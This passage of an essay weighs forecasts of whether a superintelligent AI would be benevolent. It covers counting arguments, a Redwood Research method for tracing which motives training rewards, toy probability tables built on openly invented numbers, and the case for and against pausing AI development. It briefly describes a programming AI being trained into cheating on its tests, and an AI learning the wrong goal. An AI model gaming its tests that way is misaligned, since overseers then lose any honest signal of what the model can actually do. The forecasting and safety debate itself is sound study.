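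This experiment partly supports both sides. The AI learned the wrong goal, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, and a small change in its training fixed it. But the researchers noticed the mistake because they could move the coin and watch what happened, and they could let the AI fail without serious consequences.

In a comment on the May 2026 post, a reader defended counting more generally, arguing that friendly goals will be rare however one counts, unless one puts a lot of specific information about friendliness into the counting method. The post's author replied that only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible sets of DNA for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet nearly all such animals have legs because natural selection favours them. Nobody knows how hard it is to build a training process that favours sparing people as reliably as natural selection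 favours legs.

The commenter gave some estimates, only as an illustration. A random neural network had practically no chance of being friendly, training on existing data raised the chance to about 20%, and further training raised it to perhaps 50%. Almost all of the final figure comes from beliefs about training, so the count does little to determine it.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has proposed a way to study this directly. Researchers diagram what leads to reward in a training process, then work out how an AI with each possible motive would act and which motives would be strengthened. For example, if a programming AI can score better by cheating on its tests than by writing good code, training will strengthen a willingness to cheat. This approach is more useful than counting because engineers can check it against real systems.

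The counting argument is a good reason not to assume that a Power will be kind by default. It doesn't justify near-certainty that a Power will be deadly, because it doesn't account for how strongly training favours kindness.

### A sum with invented numbers

At the 1998 symposium, Porter suggested a table of scenarios with an axis for each question on which the scenarios differ. He also wanted people to build models from explicit assumptions and see what followed, though he added the programmer's warning "Garbage In, Garbage Out". A small model like this makes it easier to see where the writers disagree about benevolence.

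Suppose that a Power's values come from one of three sources. It may discover moral truth and follow it, its designers may succeed in giving it the values they intended, or it may get its values by accident. Let w<sub>t</sub>, w<sub>d</sub> and w<sub>a</sub> be the probabilities of these sources, which add up to 1. Let b<sub>t</sub>, b<sub>d</sub> and b<sub>a</sub> be the chance that values from each source are benevolent. Then

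P(benevolent) = w<sub>t</sub>b<sub>t</sub> + w<sub>d</sub>b<sub>d</sub> + w<sub>a</sub>b<sub>a</sub>

All the numbers that follow are invented. The example uses 70% for b<sub>t</sub>, because what is right may not include what is good for humans; 90% for b<sub>d</sub>, because successful designers may not care about everybody else; and 1% for b<sub>a</sub>.

| Who is forecasting | Moral truth | Designers' success | Accident | Chance of benevolence |
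|---|---|---|---|---|
| A believer in moral truth, like Yudkowsky in 1998 | 90% | 5% | 5% | 68% |
| A believer in designers, like Bostrom in 1998 | 5% | 85% | 10% | 80% |
| A pessimist, like Yudkowsky in 2025 | 1% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| Someone who gives each source equal weight | 33% | 33% | 33% | 54% |

The pessimist's figure, for example, is 0.01 × 0.7 + 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0525. All four forecasters agree about how kind each source would make a Power and disagree only about how likely each source is. They don't need to know what a Power would think or do, but they do need to know something about where its values come from. Someone who believes that those values are completely unpredictable can't fill in a row.

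The last row isn't neutral, because its result depends on how its author divides up the sources. If he splits accidents into four kinds, such as a badly worded instruction, a flaw in training, sabotage and later drift, and gives all six sources equal weight, the chance of benevolence falls from 54% to 27%, even though he has learned nothing new about Powers.

The pessimist's answer also depends heavily on b<sub>a</sub>. Suppose an AI that learns from human writing picks up a good deal of human decency even when its designers fail, so that b<sub>a</sub> is 30% instead of 1%. The pessimist's figure then rises from 5% to 33%, with the weights unchanged.

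### What to do without knowing

Some people would refuse to give any probability. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for uncertainty that nobody can reduce to a single probability. In the discussion under *Counting arguments in AI safety*, the defender of counting doubted that anyone really has this kind of uncertainty, and proposed a bet about a separate world. The bettor wins a billion dollars if a superintelligence there doesn't kill everyone and pays one cent if it does. Anyone who takes the bet for the money must think the chance of survival is greater than one in 100 billion. The post's author replied that they might turn down bets near even odds but become more willing to bet as the odds moved further from even. This amounts to having a range of probabilities, and a person with a range can still look for a choice that makes sense across most of it.

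In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky wrote that people's beliefs about the Singularity should make little difference to what they do. They should all work to create it, including those who see no point in predicting what lies beyond it. He thought humanity's best chance of survival was to create it as fast as possible. He opposed slowing dangerous technologies because he thought the work would pass to rogue states or terrorists, and because he couldn't presume to know better than the people developing them. He compared suppressing technology to steering a car by shooting out its tyres.

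Yudkowsky now draws the opposite conclusion, and he and Soares want an international agreement to stop advancing AI. Quirk supports stopping, although he doesn't share their certainty. He says it doesn't matter whether the probability of disaster is 10%, 50% or 90%, because nobody should create a superintelligence at any of those odds. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* quotes a milder version of this view from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the US Defense Department's Joint AI Center. Shanahan is sceptical that AI will lead to extinction, but he favours prudent steps against the worst cases.

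Quirk's view is attractive because a Power is hard to undo. People who wait can still build one later, but people who build a hostile or indifferent one may never get another choice. Waiting has risks too, however. Let p be the chance that a Power turns out well if people build it now, and let d be how much they could raise that chance by waiting and learning. Let r be the chance that a war, or a careless rival who builds one first, ruins everything in the meantime. Waiting is better if

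(1 − r)(p + d) > p

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that p is 50% and d is 10 percentage points. Waiting then gives a 57% chance of a good outcome if r is 5%, but only 48% if r is 20%, which is worse than not waiting. The younger Yudkowsky thought r was large because he expected a nanotechnology war, and he doubted that delay would change humanity's basic options. If p is as low as Yudkowsky and Soares now believe, even a small d makes waiting worthwhile.

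The calculation leaves out people who would die during the delay. At the rate of 150,000 deaths a day that Yudkowsky used, about 550 million people would die in ten years, roughly 7% of everyone alive. If a kind Power would have saved them all, a decision-maker who counts only people now living should multiply 57% by 0.93, which gives 53%. Waiting would still be slightly better, but a longer delay or a smaller d could easily reverse this.

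Critics of a halt put the burden of proof on those who want one. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares make an extraordinary claim without extraordinary evidence, and propose to outlaw promising progress on that basis. This is a fair complaint about their certainty, but the case for waiting doesn't depend on that certainty if p is only 50%. A critic who wants to go ahead must argue that p is already high, that people would learn little by waiting, or that waiting would be very risky, and each of these is also a forecast.

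The blog Slate Star Codex made a related point about a reader who was extremely sure that human-level AI would never arrive. To be sure at odds of a million to one, a person must think he could make a million predictions about similarly difficult matters and be wrong only about once. Few people have a record that justifies such confidence, and the same test applies to anyone equally sure of doom.

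Other critics take the danger more seriously but think campaigns for a pause get in the way of better measures. *Against doom and pause AI* lists research into how models work, safety evaluations, and conditions a model must meet before release. Alexander Turner, whose theorem on power-seeking had seemed to support the pessimists, later wrote a memo criticising the best-known counting arguments. Writing as TurnTrout, he worried that campaigners in Washington were basing some of their proposals on unsound reasoning. A halt is compatible in principle with the other measures, since researchers could keep testing existing models while companies stopped building more capable ones. The two groups disagree mainly about which to ask governments for first.
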